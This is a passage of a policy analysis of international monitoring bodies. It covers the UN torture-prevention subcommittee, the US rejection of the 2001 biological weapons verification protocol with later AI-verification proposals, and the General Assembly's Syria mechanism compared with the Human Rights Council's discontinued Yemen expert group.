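The protocol took effect in June 2006, after 20 states had ratified it. It had 94 members by April 2025, according to UN Geneva's *Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report* (2025). UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, later reported that Bangladesh and Colombia had joined. The American prediction that few countries would join was wrong. But the United States, China, India and Russia together hold roughly two-fifths of the world's prisoners, and the Subcommittee cannot visit any of their prisons. Not every country that voted for the protocol joined it. Canada defended the text in the Third Committee but had still not joined by 2025.

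Their absence did not stop the Subcommittee from working elsewhere. A visit to a prison in Honduras or Mongolia can help the people held there whether or not the United States has joined. An arms treaty is different, because states may refuse to give up a weapon while their rivals keep it. Some governments also wanted the visits. Mungoven said Mexico and some African countries had championed the protocol because their officials recognised a problem with torture and wanted outside help with reform. This fits what Gruber's theory suggests about when smaller states can go ahead alone. Costa Rica and its allies did not need access to American territory, although they had chosen to rely partly on American money.

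The Subcommittee made eight visits a year in 2023 and 2024. During the 2024 visits, its members went to more than 170 places of detention and held over 1,400 individual and group interviews. By the end of 2025, it had sent governments 95 reports, and they had allowed it to publish 58, according to UN Geneva's *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report* (2026). At eight visits a year, the Subcommittee can reach each of the protocol's roughly 96 members once every 12 years. Peru, for example, received its first visit in 2013 and its second in 2025. The European committee covered at most 44 countries in its first 15 years and made about a dozen visits a year, so it could return to each country about every four years.

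National bodies are supposed to make up for these long gaps. The Subcommittee's chair, María Luisa Romero, has pointed out that they can keep visiting when the Subcommittee cannot. Madagascar, Nigeria and South Africa created theirs in 2025, a year or two after the Subcommittee had visited them, which suggests that the visits had some influence. But in April 2025 the Subcommittee counted 12 members that had not met their obligation to create a national body, some of them more than ten years late. The number of visits and national bodies is also a poor measure of how much torture they prevent. In 2024 the inspectors were still finding overcrowding, excessive pre-trial detention and impunity for torture.

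A country can join the protocol and still keep inspectors out of its prisons. Australia ratified it in 2017, but in October 2022 the Subcommittee suspended a visit there because officials had refused its members entry to several jails and detention facilities. A senior official in New South Wales defended the refusal, according to Al Jazeera's *UN ends Australia anti-torture mission after inspectors barred* (2022). The Subcommittee ended the visit for good in February 2023, as Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Terminates Visit To Australia* (2023) reported. The national government had accepted the inspectors, but a state government that ran prisons would not let them in. The American delegation had raised much the same problem 20 years earlier, although in Australia's case the treaty plainly required the whole country to comply.

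The UN's cash shortage, caused partly by late American and Chinese payments, has affected many more visits. In February 2025 the Subcommittee postponed its first visit of the year, to Serbia, and then three more. Romero said the crisis had "paralysed our operations", in a statement carried by Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Postpones First 2025 Visit*. Visits resumed in June, but the Subcommittee completed only four of the eight it had planned for the year, to Peru, Serbia, New Zealand and Mozambique. At that rate, it would visit each country in the protocol about once every 24 years.

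The UN torture prevention body planned six visits for 2026, three of them carried over from the year before, according to Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Announces 2026 Visit Plan As Liquidity Challenges Persist* (2025). It paid for its visit to Mexico out of savings. In April 2026 the vice-chair presented the annual report in Geneva because the cash shortage kept the chair from attending.

The funding amendment that the United States lost in 2002 might have protected the Subcommittee from some of this, because the protocol's member states would have paid for it directly and late payments by non-members would have mattered less. But the two older committees had run short of money under that arrangement, and some poorer states might never have joined if they had expected to pay.

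## Verification of the ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. Diplomats spent six and a half years negotiating a protocol that would have added them, until the United States rejected it in July 2001. The other governments could have gone ahead without the United States, much as states did when they adopted the torture protocol in 2002, but they decided not to. The United States took most of the blame, although several other governments had not accepted the text either.

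### A ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and supported a British proposal for an international ban. Negotiators finished the treaty quickly, partly because they left inspection out. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors, and many Western officials thought the weapons too unreliable to be worth a long argument. There also seemed to be little to inspect. The United States had already promised to destroy its stockpile, and no other state admitted to having one (Pearson, Dando and Sims, *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, 2001).

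A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. In 1986 members agreed to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but nobody could enforce this and many sent nothing.

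In 1991 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. The group met in 1992 and 1993, chaired by the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, and assessed 21 possible measures, from monitoring scientific publications to taking samples on site. It concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could increase confidence that states were complying. Unlike the favourable study of France's satellite plan, the VEREX study led to negotiations. In September 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group, also chaired by Tóth, to draft a legally binding agreement.

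The United States strongly supported this at the time. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the conference that all the measures should be "mandatory and legally binding", and an American paper proposed short-notice on-site measures.

### What Tóth proposed

By 2001 the group's draft was 343 pages long and full of competing wordings in square brackets. That spring Tóth offered a 218-page compromise, the "composite text". Each member would declare its most relevant sites every year, such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors would visit a random selection of these sites to check the declarations, and could make further visits if a declaration left questions open. Any member could request an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak of disease. A new standing organisation with a small permanent staff would run the system. Pearson and colleagues compared this with what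 the convention already offered:

| | Convention alone | Tóth's text |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Patchy information exchange | Compulsory |
| Routine visits | None | To randomly selected declared sites |
| Unclear declarations | No procedure | Written questions, then a meeting, then a visit |
| Suspected weapons site | Consultations, or a complaint to the Security Council | Investigation on site |
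| Suspected use of a weapon | Possible UN investigation, if the state concerned invites one | Investigation in the field |

The routine visits would have been rare. Pearson and colleagues assumed that states would declare about 2,500 sites worldwide and that inspectors would visit 3.6 per cent of them each year, or 90 sites. If the choice were purely random, the chance that a given site would receive at least one visit in ten years would be:

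*1 − (1 − 0.036)¹⁰ ≈ 31 per cent*

The main model for the text was the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which already had inspectors. In 2000 they planned to visit 8 per cent of the plants in one category of the chemical industry, but only 0.1 per cent of those in the largest.

### The American objections

On 23 and 24 July 2001, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks supported Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision. On 25 July, Mahley announced that the United States could not support the text, "even with changes" (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). According to the Arms Control Association, he also declined to endorse further negotiations.

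Mahley mainly argued that inspectors would not find anything. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of factories, which are recognisable because the chemicals are toxic and corrosive. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could, under some conditions, work on weapons. Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and that the list kept changing. States would declare only some of their sites, and inspectors would visit only some of those, mostly in countries unlikely to have a weapons programme.

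Suppose a country has 5,000 such sites and declares 50 of them. If its secret programme is equally likely to be at any of the 5,000, the chance that inspectors visit that site in a given year is 1 per cent of 3.6 per cent, or about 1 in 2,800. A cheating government could reduce the chance to zero by using a site it did not have to declare.

Mahley also thought the visits could do harm. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of a company's market, and its equipment layout can reveal how the company keeps costs down. Tóth's text allowed hosts to shield such information, but Mahley argued that hosts that often did so would attract suspicion. The United States had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, so it had the most military secrets at risk.

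More intrusive inspections would not have satisfied him, because he believed that even the most intrusive ones physically possible would give incomplete and inaccurate results. He was rejecting what he called the traditional approach, which Dando and Whitby (2025), drawing on a former senior CIA official, describe as declarations combined with routine and challenge inspections. Not all American experts agreed with him. Two weeks earlier, at the congressional hearing where Mahley reported on the talks (*The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001), the former ambassador James Leonard had said that completing the imperfect protocol would make the country safer.

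### Could inspectors have found anything?

Pearson, who had run Britain's chemical and biological defence laboratory, and his colleagues were committed supporters of the protocol. They answered that Mahley was judging the text by the wrong standard. The 1994 mandate was to strengthen the convention and confidence in it, and did not mention uncovering secret programmes. Without the protocol, governments would have to keep relying on press reports and intelligence.

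They also denied that the selection of declared sites would be nearly random, since the negotiators had chosen the categories that mattered most. Canada expected to declare 30 to 50 sites, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 between them. If a weapons programme used one of a country's leading laboratories, the chance of a visit would be much higher than 1 in 2,800.

The United States was partly responsible for the gaps in the declarations, because it had persuaded the group to include fewer defence and production sites. Mahley replied that closing the gaps would expose more secrets. That dilemma was real, but it was not new in 2001. Three years earlier, the United States had joined 28 other states in a paper calling for declarations, visits, investigations and an organisation to run them. Mahley said his government had been raising its concerns since 1995. Pearson and colleagues counted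 only 16 American working papers among more than 450 and found no fundamental objection in them, although delegates also raise objections in meetings. The change of president in January 2001 probably mattered more than any new technical finding.

Several governments, including Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and Brazil, held trial visits at laboratories and vaccine plants during the 1990s. They generally reported that a visiting team could check whether a site's work matched its description without learning trade secrets. Similarly, Pearson and colleagues say that chemical inspections did not cause the predicted damage to companies. But the trials provided little evidence about whether visits could detect a weapons programme, since the hosts cooperated and had none to hide.

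Inspectors have visited countries that had secret biological weapons programmes. In January 1991 American and British experts, who knew from a defector what to look for, toured four Soviet institutes. They left convinced that scientists there were working on weapons, although their hosts denied it. When UN inspectors first visited Iraq's Al Hakam plant in 1991, the Iraqis said it was for animal feed. In 1995, after inspectors had traced imports of far more growth medium than Iraqi hospitals could use, Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme and to making anthrax and botulinum toxin at the plant.

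In both countries, the visits were useful because the inspectors also had intelligence or trade records. That is a stronger argument for investigating suspicious sites than for visiting sites at random. Mahley spent most of his statement on declarations and random visits, where his case was strongest.

His fear of false accusations also has some support. Soviet officials toured American sites in December 1991 and then reported that the United States still had a weapons programme. One of them, Ken Alibek, later wrote that they had found no evidence of it.

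Some critics suspected that the United States had more specific secrets to protect. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb, assembled a small plant from commercially available equipment, and planned to make a stronger strain of anthrax. The government said all this work was for defence. Inspectors might well have asked about these projects, but it is an inference that they influenced the July decision.

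### The other doubters

Mahley also complained about other governments. He quoted demands from that same week to delete the protection for company secrets and to dissolve separate export controls once the protocol took effect. The second demand mainly targeted the Australia Group, an informal arrangement in which mostly Western states coordinate export controls on dual-use biological and chemical goods. China, Iran and Pakistan had long objected to such controls. They had a reasonable case, because the convention promises members the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and the controls kept some of these from developing countries.

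He also criticised attempts to define the convention's terms more narrowly and to restrict investigations of disease outbreaks. He did not say who was responsible, but Russia was the main advocate of definitions. A list of banned germs and quantities would have given inspectors a clear standard to check against, though it might also have implied that anything unlisted was allowed.

It is therefore doubtful that all 50 or so supporters would have approved the same protocol, since a government that called the text a basis for decision could still demand changes later. Some American critics believed that the talks would have deadlocked anyway, because certain states would have withheld agreement until they got what they wanted on exports. But governments often hold on to demands until the last night of a negotiation and then drop them. On the day of the American announcement, India said in *Statement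 by Ambassador Rakesh Sood* (Sood, 2001) that it was confident the session could conclude a protocol, even though India had its own complaints about export controls.

Because the United States rejected the text, none of these governments had to decide whether to accept it. Canada and South Africa expressed regret, according to Islamweb's *US Rejects Anti-Germ Warfare Accord* (2001), and Cuba's ambassador hoped that the talks would not become "a new hostage of the unilateralism" of the superpower. A government that had intended to reject the text could criticise Washington for rejecting it.

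The other states could have continued without the United States. Governments meeting in Bonn had done so that same week, when they agreed on rules for the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which the United States had rejected in March. But Rissanen (2001) reported in *BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward* that within two weeks it was clear that countries would not "do a Kyoto". The session ended in August without even an agreed report, because delegations could not settle how to describe the American role.

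Other states may have had good reason to wait for the United States. Without it, a protocol would not have covered the largest declared biodefence programme or much of the world's biotechnology industry, and would have lost up to a quarter of its budget. Russia and China would also have had little reason to admit inspectors if their rival did not.

The other governments with doubts about the text hardly had to do anything to shift the blame to Washington, though blame shifting usually takes some effort. Weaver's theory of blame avoidance suggests that Washington should have let the text fail quietly in the dispute over export controls. Mahley instead said that his government was "not going to mislead anyone", and the United States became the obvious culprit. It is unknown how many delegations were privately relieved, but the European Union does not appear to have been among them, since it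 kept pressing for a binding agreement that autumn.

### The last day of the 2001 conference

The convention's members met in November 2001 to review it, weeks after letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. President George W. Bush had proposed measures including national criminal laws against biological weapons and a UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks. John Bolton, a senior State Department official, told the conference that the protocol would have given cheats a "safe harbor". Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002), in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, replied that cheats would probably not have joined, for fear of exposure. This partly concedes Bolton's point, since inspectors would then have visited only the states that joined, although staying out might itself have looked suspicious.

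Bolton also accused several members of violating the convention. Pearson and colleagues recount that a journalist repeatedly asked him why the United States had not used the convention's consultation procedure, but he gave no reason. Cuba had used that procedure in 1997 over its accusation against the United States.

The Ad Hoc Group still formally existed. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, an article written after the American refusal, argued that the group should continue because its mandate had no time limit. The European Union told the conference that the mandate remained "fully in force". On 7 December, the last day, the United States proposed ending the mandate and holding annual meetings instead. It had not warned its European allies, who were furious. Tóth, who was also presiding over this conference, suspended it for a year to keep it from failing completely.

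When the members returned in November 2002, they agreed to hold annual meetings on narrower subjects, such as national laws and the security of dangerous germs. They never formally ended the group's mandate, but it has not met since. The consensus rule allowed the United States to stop the group's work but not to abolish the group.

### Kazakhstan's agency and the working group

In September 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan proposed an International Agency for Biological Safety. Kazakhstan had a credible interest in the subject because it had inherited one of the Soviet Union's largest anthrax factories and dismantled it with American help. The agency would be based on the convention and accountable to the UN Security Council. Accountability to the Council might have reassured its permanent members, but it would also have let any of them obstruct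 an inquiry into its own laboratories. Kazakhstan has continued to promote the idea, but the agency has not been created.

In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification as one of the group's seven topics, alongside others such as scientific developments, help for victims of an attack, and finance. The group works by consensus and reports to a review conference in 2027.

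Under the draft that the BWC working group was negotiating in 2026, members would create one body to review scientific developments and another to coordinate international assistance. Neither would carry out inspections, and the 2027 conference would set up another working group to deal with verification. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) reported in February that delegations clearly agreed on creating this new group but not on what it should discuss. The United States wanted it to cover only the articles that ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some of them wanted to include the promise of peaceful exchange. Delegations also argued about a reference to "possible legally-binding measures", wording that members had already accepted in 2022.

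CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) identified Iran and Russia as the two delegations that raised objections in recent sessions. Iran is under heavy sanctions, and importing countries want a way to challenge export refusals. Russia wants members to report on their military laboratories abroad. It has accused the United States of running a weapons programme in Ukraine, which Washington denies, and in 2022 the Security Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation.

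But the same daily reports show that the United States also resisted. In August it questioned the words "legally-binding". It was the only delegation to speak against accepting money from donors outside the convention, such as the European Union, and it did not make its reasons clear. It alone also held out against compromise wording on the selection of scientific experts. If the talks collapse, Russia and Iran will probably get most of the blame, and the United States may not have to say whether it would accept binding verification. Its position would then resemble that of the quieter doubters in 2001.

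By the end of August, delegations had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to the secretariat's count in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But no paragraph binds any state until all states accept the whole document. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding". The group's last session is due to open on 7 December 2026.

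### President Trump's offer of AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". An analyst at the Carnegie Endowment called the declaration unexpected, and it seemed to reverse more than two decades of American policy. NTI, an American NGO that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed Trump's announcement.

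Little followed the speech. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a sceptical observer who had attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, found no fact sheet, concept note or working paper behind it. The members' annual meeting in December 2025 was a chance to explain it, although Russia blocked the agenda and the meeting lasted only one day. The United States held a lunchtime side event. The first question listed on its flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?", though the flyer also said the event would cover verification.

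Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. According to The Trench, he discussed verification only in his final paragraph and did not connect it with AI. Officials avoided a question about how to check that such a system worked. In August 2026 the United States and Germany held another side event, which UNODA described in its programme as covering AI tools for "implementation".

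AI could still help with one of Mahley's objections from 2001, that no inventory of biological sites could be complete or up to date. An article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review describes how AI could compare states' declarations with public and commercial information in many languages and identify omissions. Software could do this for thousands of sites far more cheaply than inspectors could visit them. With access to the trade records, it might also have detected something like Iraq's purchases of growth medium.

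But a discrepancy in the records only shows where to ask questions. Inspectors would still need the right to enter the laboratory, and a government accused on the basis of an American model's output would probably demand to see the model and its data. Tóth's text at least provided for on-site investigations. The United States has not said what access it would grant under its own proposal.

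## Evidence-gathering bodies for Syria and Yemen

In December 2016 the UN General Assembly created a body to collect evidence of war crimes in Syria, over the objections of Syria and Russia. Nine months later the Human Rights Council appointed a group of experts to examine abuses in the war in Yemen, after Saudi Arabia had tried to prevent any international inquiry. Neither body could arrest anyone, and each needed the government's permission to enter the country it was investigating. The Syria body is still working, but the Council ended the Yemen group in October 2021.

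### From the Security Council to the Assembly

Syria never joined the International Criminal Court, a permanent court that tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide, so the court could investigate the Syrian war as a whole only if the Security Council referred it. France proposed a referral in May 2014 with 65 co-sponsors. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted for it, but Russia and China vetoed it.

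According to the United Nations' *Referral of Syria to International Criminal Court Fails* (2014), Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, objected that the Council's earlier referral of Libya had thrown "oil on the fire" and that the court had avoided the question of NATO's bombing there. China argued that a referral should respect Syria's own courts, and that forcing one through would make it harder to resume peace talks in Geneva. The complaint about Libya had some basis, since Russia had voted for that referral and then watched NATO help overthrow the government. The argument about peace talks was weaker, and France answered that there was no peace process left to threaten.

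Churkin also pointed out that the United States had not joined the court to which it wanted to send Syria. UN diplomats told The Moscow Times (2014) that Washington backed the text only after making sure that the court could not prosecute Israel over its occupation of the Golan Heights.

Churkin asked why France had forced a vote it was certain to lose. The vote put the two vetoes on record, and supporters of an investigation later used them to justify going outside the Security Council. When Liechtenstein presented its plan to the General Assembly in December 2016, its delegate began with the damage that vetoes had done to diplomacy over Syria.

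Liechtenstein, which has fewer than 40,000 people, worked with Qatar on a proposal for an International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism. It would gather and preserve evidence of crimes in Syria and prepare case files for any court that had jurisdiction over them or might have it in future. The UN General Assembly's draft resolution, *International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism to Assist in the Investigation and Prosecution* (2016), listed many European states as sponsors, but also Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Yemen.

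The draft is dated 19 December, and the Assembly adopted it two days later by 105 votes to 15, with 52 abstentions. Egypt's delegate complained that a small group of states had treated the text like a "military secret", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Second Committee Reports by Adopting 37 Texts*. Singapore abstained because it found the terms unclear, and Vietnam abstained because the sponsors had not consulted everyone concerned. These complaints were fair, but the speed also left opponents little time to organise. By contrast, the satellite agency France proposed was still under discussion four years later.

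### Was the Syria mechanism legal?

Syria's delegate relied on Article 12 of the UN Charter, which bars the General Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is exercising its functions regarding that dispute. The Assembly's president replied that "is exercising" had come to mean exercising at that moment. Syria protested but did not formally challenge the ruling.

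Russia set out a fuller argument two months later, in the Permanent Mission of the Russian Federation to the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 8 February 2017* (2017):

1. Analysing evidence and preparing case files is prosecutors' work.
2. The Assembly has no power to prosecute, and cannot give a body powers that it lacks itself.
3. Creating the mechanism therefore required either Syria's consent or a binding decision by the Security Council.
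4. The sponsors had neither, so the mechanism had no legal standing and the UN could not appoint its head or accept donations for it.

The weak step in Russia's objection is the first, as Just Security's *Russia Maintains Objection to General Assembly’s Mechanism for Syria* argued. Unlike a prosecutor, the mechanism cannot charge people. It depends on states, organisations and individuals to hand over information voluntarily, and it cannot enter Syria without Syria's consent. The Charter allows the Assembly to discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and to create bodies that help it do so. Campaign groups were already collecting evidence of crimes in Syria without anyone's authorisation, so it is hard to see why the Assembly needed special powers to do the same.

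Russia was right that the Assembly had never created such a body before. It also had a good point about fairness, because the Secretary-General's terms of reference left the mechanism to write its own procedural guarantees, which matter to anyone who may stand trial on the basis of its files. National courts can still exclude evidence that does not meet their standards, so this was a reason to write better rules rather than to have no mechanism. Russia told the Fifth Committee in December 2025 that it still considered the resolution invalid.

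### Who should pay for it?

The resolution adopted by the UN General Assembly, *International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism to Assist in the Investigation and Prosecution* (2017), provided that the mechanism would be "initially funded by voluntary contributions". This spared the sponsors an immediate fight over the UN's regular budget. But Ecuador said that relying on donors would undermine the mechanism's impartiality, and Argentina, Guatemala and Mexico, which voted for it, also worried about where its money would come from. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that the mechanism had trouble raising enough to hire professional staff and install security systems.

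In 2018 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to put the mechanism into the regular budget for 2020. He proposed $17.81 million and 60 temporary posts, according to *EU and Member States safeguard UN annual budget for 2020*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS). Russia responded with two drafts that would have removed every reference to the mechanism from the UN's plans and budget. It argued that regular funding was really meant to make an illegitimate body look legitimate. Syria suggested that the sponsors pay for the mechanism with their own taxpayers' money.

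The Fifth Committee rejected the first Russian draft by 88 votes to 18, with 47 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *In First Annual Budget Since 1973, Fifth Committee Approves $3.07 Billion*. China co-sponsored the second draft. The United States, during President Trump's first term, spoke in favour of regular funding. Russia and Syria then said they would consider the outcome when paying their UN dues. Russia's share of the mechanism's budget was only about $430,000, so this mattered more as a precedent than for the money. Russia tried again in 2020 and lost by 92 to 21, with 45 abstentions.

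The mechanism meanwhile became useful to prosecutors. Between 2018 and 2023 it received 325 requests for assistance from 16 jurisdictions, according to the United Nations University's *Cases of Practice* (2024). It also served as a model for a similar body on Myanmar, which the Human Rights Council created in 2018.

### The first two attempts on Yemen

In March 2015 a coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing the Houthis, an armed movement that had seized Yemen's capital. By the end of September the war had killed at least 2,350 civilians, most of them in airstrikes, according to Human Rights Watch (2015). The UN's High Commissioner for Human Rights recommended an independent international inquiry. The Netherlands drafted a resolution that would have sent a UN mission to report on abuses by all sides, and Germany and six other European states co-sponsored it.

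Britain's ambassador in Geneva wrote on Twitter that his government would support the Dutch draft, but Britain then did little to promote it. Human Rights Watch concluded that ministers had told their diplomats to back off, which is a reasonable inference, but no such instruction has been published. Britain had approved 37 export licences for military goods to Saudi Arabia since March and had liaison staff in the coalition's headquarters. The United States, which also supported the coalition, said nothing about the draft until 28 September and then endorsed it. France did not actively support the draft.

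On 30 September the Netherlands withdrew its draft, which called for an inquiry. Two days later the Council adopted an Arab Group text by consensus, with British and American support. That text offered technical assistance to a Yemeni committee that would investigate instead. Saudi Arabia did not have to defeat an inquiry in a vote because its own group's text replaced the Dutch draft.

In 2017 the Netherlands tried again, with Canada, and asked for a commission of inquiry. Saudi Arabia sent other governments a letter warning that adopting the proposal "may negatively affect" their political and economic relations with the kingdom, according to The Express Tribune. An Associated Press story carried by Fox News said the AP had obtained the letter and two Western diplomats had confirmed that their countries received it. The Saudi ambassador in Geneva said he was not aware of the letter.

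This is unusually good evidence of a threat over a monitoring body, but the letter's effect is harder to judge. Saudi Arabia also argued that an international investigation would duplicate one that Yemen's recognised government was already running. The UN did not consider the Yemeni investigation credible. On 12 September, during the Council's discussions, the coalition also published findings from its own investigators, and Saudi diplomats cited them as a reason not to create an international body, according to Human Rights Watch.

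A second Associated Press story carried by Fox News said that the United States, France and Britain, all major arms suppliers to the Saudis, "showed little appetite" for a commission. In IBTimes UK's *UK to block UN probe into Yemen war*, David Mepham of Human Rights Watch accused Britain of treating the coalition's investigations as a substitute for an independent one. The Dutch and their allies settled for a "group of eminent experts", which the Council created without a vote. Saudi Arabia got a less prominent body with a more limited reach, but it did not prevent the appointment of international investigators.

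### The vote that ended the Yemen group

The experts' mandate lasted one year, so their supporters had to win a new vote every autumn.

| Year | For renewal | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 21 | 8 | 18 |
| 2019 | 22 | 12 | 11 |
| 2020 | 22 | 12 | 12 |
| 2021 | 18 | 21 | 7 |

In 2021 the Netherlands asked the UN Human Rights Council to extend the mandate of its expert group on Yemen by two years. Saudi Arabia no longer had a seat on the Council, but its ally Bahrain called for a vote, and the Council rejected the resolution. Britain and France voted to keep the group, even though its experts had criticised both of them the year before for supplying weapons to the Saudi-led coalition. The United States had left the Council in 2018 and could only observe. According to Reuters, as cited by Common Dreams (2021), it was the first time the Council had defeated a resolution.

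According to HRITC's *The Human Rights Council rejects a draft resolution to extend the mandate*, the Arab Group argued that renewing the experts' mandate would encourage the Houthis to continue their coup and ignore the Security Council. The argument was not very persuasive, because the experts had also reported possible war crimes by the Houthis.

Dozens of human rights organisations alleged that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had "bribed, coerced and arm-twisted" Council members, as quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Groups Call on U.N. to Relaunch Yemen War Crimes Probe* (2021). The Saudi letter of 2017 makes pressure plausible, but it is not evidence of what happened in 2021. Changes in the Council's membership also help explain the result. China, Cuba, Russia and Uzbekistan took seats in January 2021 and voted against renewal.

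### Why one survived

The sponsors of the Syria mechanism gave it no end date, so its opponents needed a majority to close it, while the Yemen group's opponents only had to prevent a majority from renewing it. The Security Council also had to renew the mandate of another Syria investigation, which it set up in 2015 with the international chemical weapons inspectorate to identify who was behind chemical attacks. Russia, which called that investigation's methods flawed, vetoed the renewal in late 2017, but it has failed to close the mechanism that the General Assembly created.

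However, an end date alone would probably not have ended the Syria mechanism. In the 2020 budget vote, Russia would have had to persuade 36 of the 92 opposing states to switch sides. In the 47-member Human Rights Council, the Yemen group would have continued if two states had switched sides. A wealthy government can change the result much more easily in a small forum, whether by persuasion or by threats.

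The opponents also differed in their economic influence. Saudi Arabia could promise or withhold trade, aid and arms contracts, and three powerful Western governments wanted good relations with it. Syria's government was isolated, and Russia had less economic influence over most of the states that supported the mechanism. The rich Gulf states also supported the mechanism. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain sponsored an investigation of the war in Syria but opposed one of the war in Yemen, in which they were fighting.

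In December 2021 campaigners asked the General Assembly to create an equivalent mechanism for Yemen, according to Informed Comment (2021), but the Assembly did not do so. No state has a veto in the Assembly, so the difficulty was probably finding governments willing to lead a campaign against Saudi Arabia without the Gulf states that had helped in 2016. Earlier in 2021, the International Commission of Jurists' *Yemen* (2021) had recalled a request for a longer or permanent mandate for the experts. Such a mandate would have removed the yearly vote, but adopting it would still have required a majority.

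Syria kept the mechanism out, and Yemen's government and the coalition stopped admitting the experts after their first report in 2018. Both bodies continued from abroad, so access to the country does not explain the difference. More evidence had left Syria, including thousands of photographs of dead detainees that a military photographer known as Caesar had smuggled out. Large numbers of Syrian witnesses, and some suspects, had also reached Europe, where prosecutors could bring cases and needed the mechanism's files. Far fewer Yemenis had reached Europe. The Yemen experts mainly published reports, which embarrassed governments every year but gave few prosecutors a practical reason to defend the group.

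### Fighting a body through its budget

Before the Council ended the Yemen group, China and Russia had tried to limit its funding. Datt lists four joint proposals in 2019 and 2020 that would have made the UN absorb the group's costs within existing budgets or denied the group temporary staff. The proposals, which also covered many other inquiries, all failed.

In 2021 China and Russia went further, proposing to remove all the money for 17 Human Rights Council resolutions and suggesting that voluntary contributions pay for them instead. Russia had argued in 2017 that the UN could not lawfully accept such contributions for the Syria mechanism. The two positions are legally compatible, because Russia objected to the mechanism's creation as well as its funding, but either would have left investigators with less secure funding or none.

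Since 2022 Russia and a group of allies have forced a vote every year. Some governments have also asked for votes on just the inquiries into their own countries.

| Vote | Proposed cut | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, committee | Russia and allies: several inquiries | 15 | 80 | 57 |
| 2022, committee | Ethiopia: its own inquiry | 32 | 71 | 50 |
| 2023, committee | Russia and allies: several inquiries | 17 | 73 | 52 |
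| 2023, committee | Sudan: its own inquiry | 34 | 72 | 38 |
| 2024, committee | Russia and allies: several inquiries | 15 | 79 | 52 |
| 2025, Assembly | Russia: several inquiries | 14 | 84 | 53 |

Ethiopia and Sudan received about twice as many votes as Russia's group, though neither country came close to winning. Other African governments may have been willing to help a neighbour but not to endorse ending inquiries into North Korea or the war in Ukraine.

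Russia prepared its December 2025 proposal to cut funding for human rights resolutions with China, Belarus, North Korea, Eritrea, Iran, Nicaragua, Sudan and Venezuela, according to Ukrinform's *UNGA rejects Russia’s bid to block funding for Human Rights resolutions*. After losing in the Fifth Committee, Russia proposed the cut again in the full Assembly as an oral amendment and lost by 84 votes to 14, with 53 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted a 2026 UN budget of $3.45 billion, which largely followed the Secretary-General's proposal to reduce spending by 15 per cent and staff by nearly 19 per cent.

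Unpaid dues add to the effect of these cuts. Members owed a record $1.57 billion in regular dues at the end of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts*. The shortage has already delayed visits under the torture prevention protocol, and a rule on unspent money makes it worse. If the Assembly approves $10 million for an investigation but $2 million arrives too late in the year to spend, the UN must credit that $2 million against members' future dues. If the Assembly approves another $10 million the next year, the UN can collect only $8 million in new payments. The UN can even have to return money it never received, because the rule also applies to dues that members haven't paid.

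Secretary-General António Guterres warned early in 2026 that the UN could run out of cash by July. One remedy was to suspend the credits, but in March the Fifth Committee postponed the decision to its next session. The Group of 77, which represents developing countries, blamed the delay on late documents and unanswered questions. At the same session, Russia proposed denying money to a panel of experts on Iran, and the committee rejected the proposal by 74 votes to 10, with 48 abstentions.

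The Syria mechanism's supporters moved it to the regular budget so that its work would not depend on a few donors. Its funding is now harder for opponents to vote away, but the money depends on the United States and China paying their dues on time.

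## The UN scientific panel on AI

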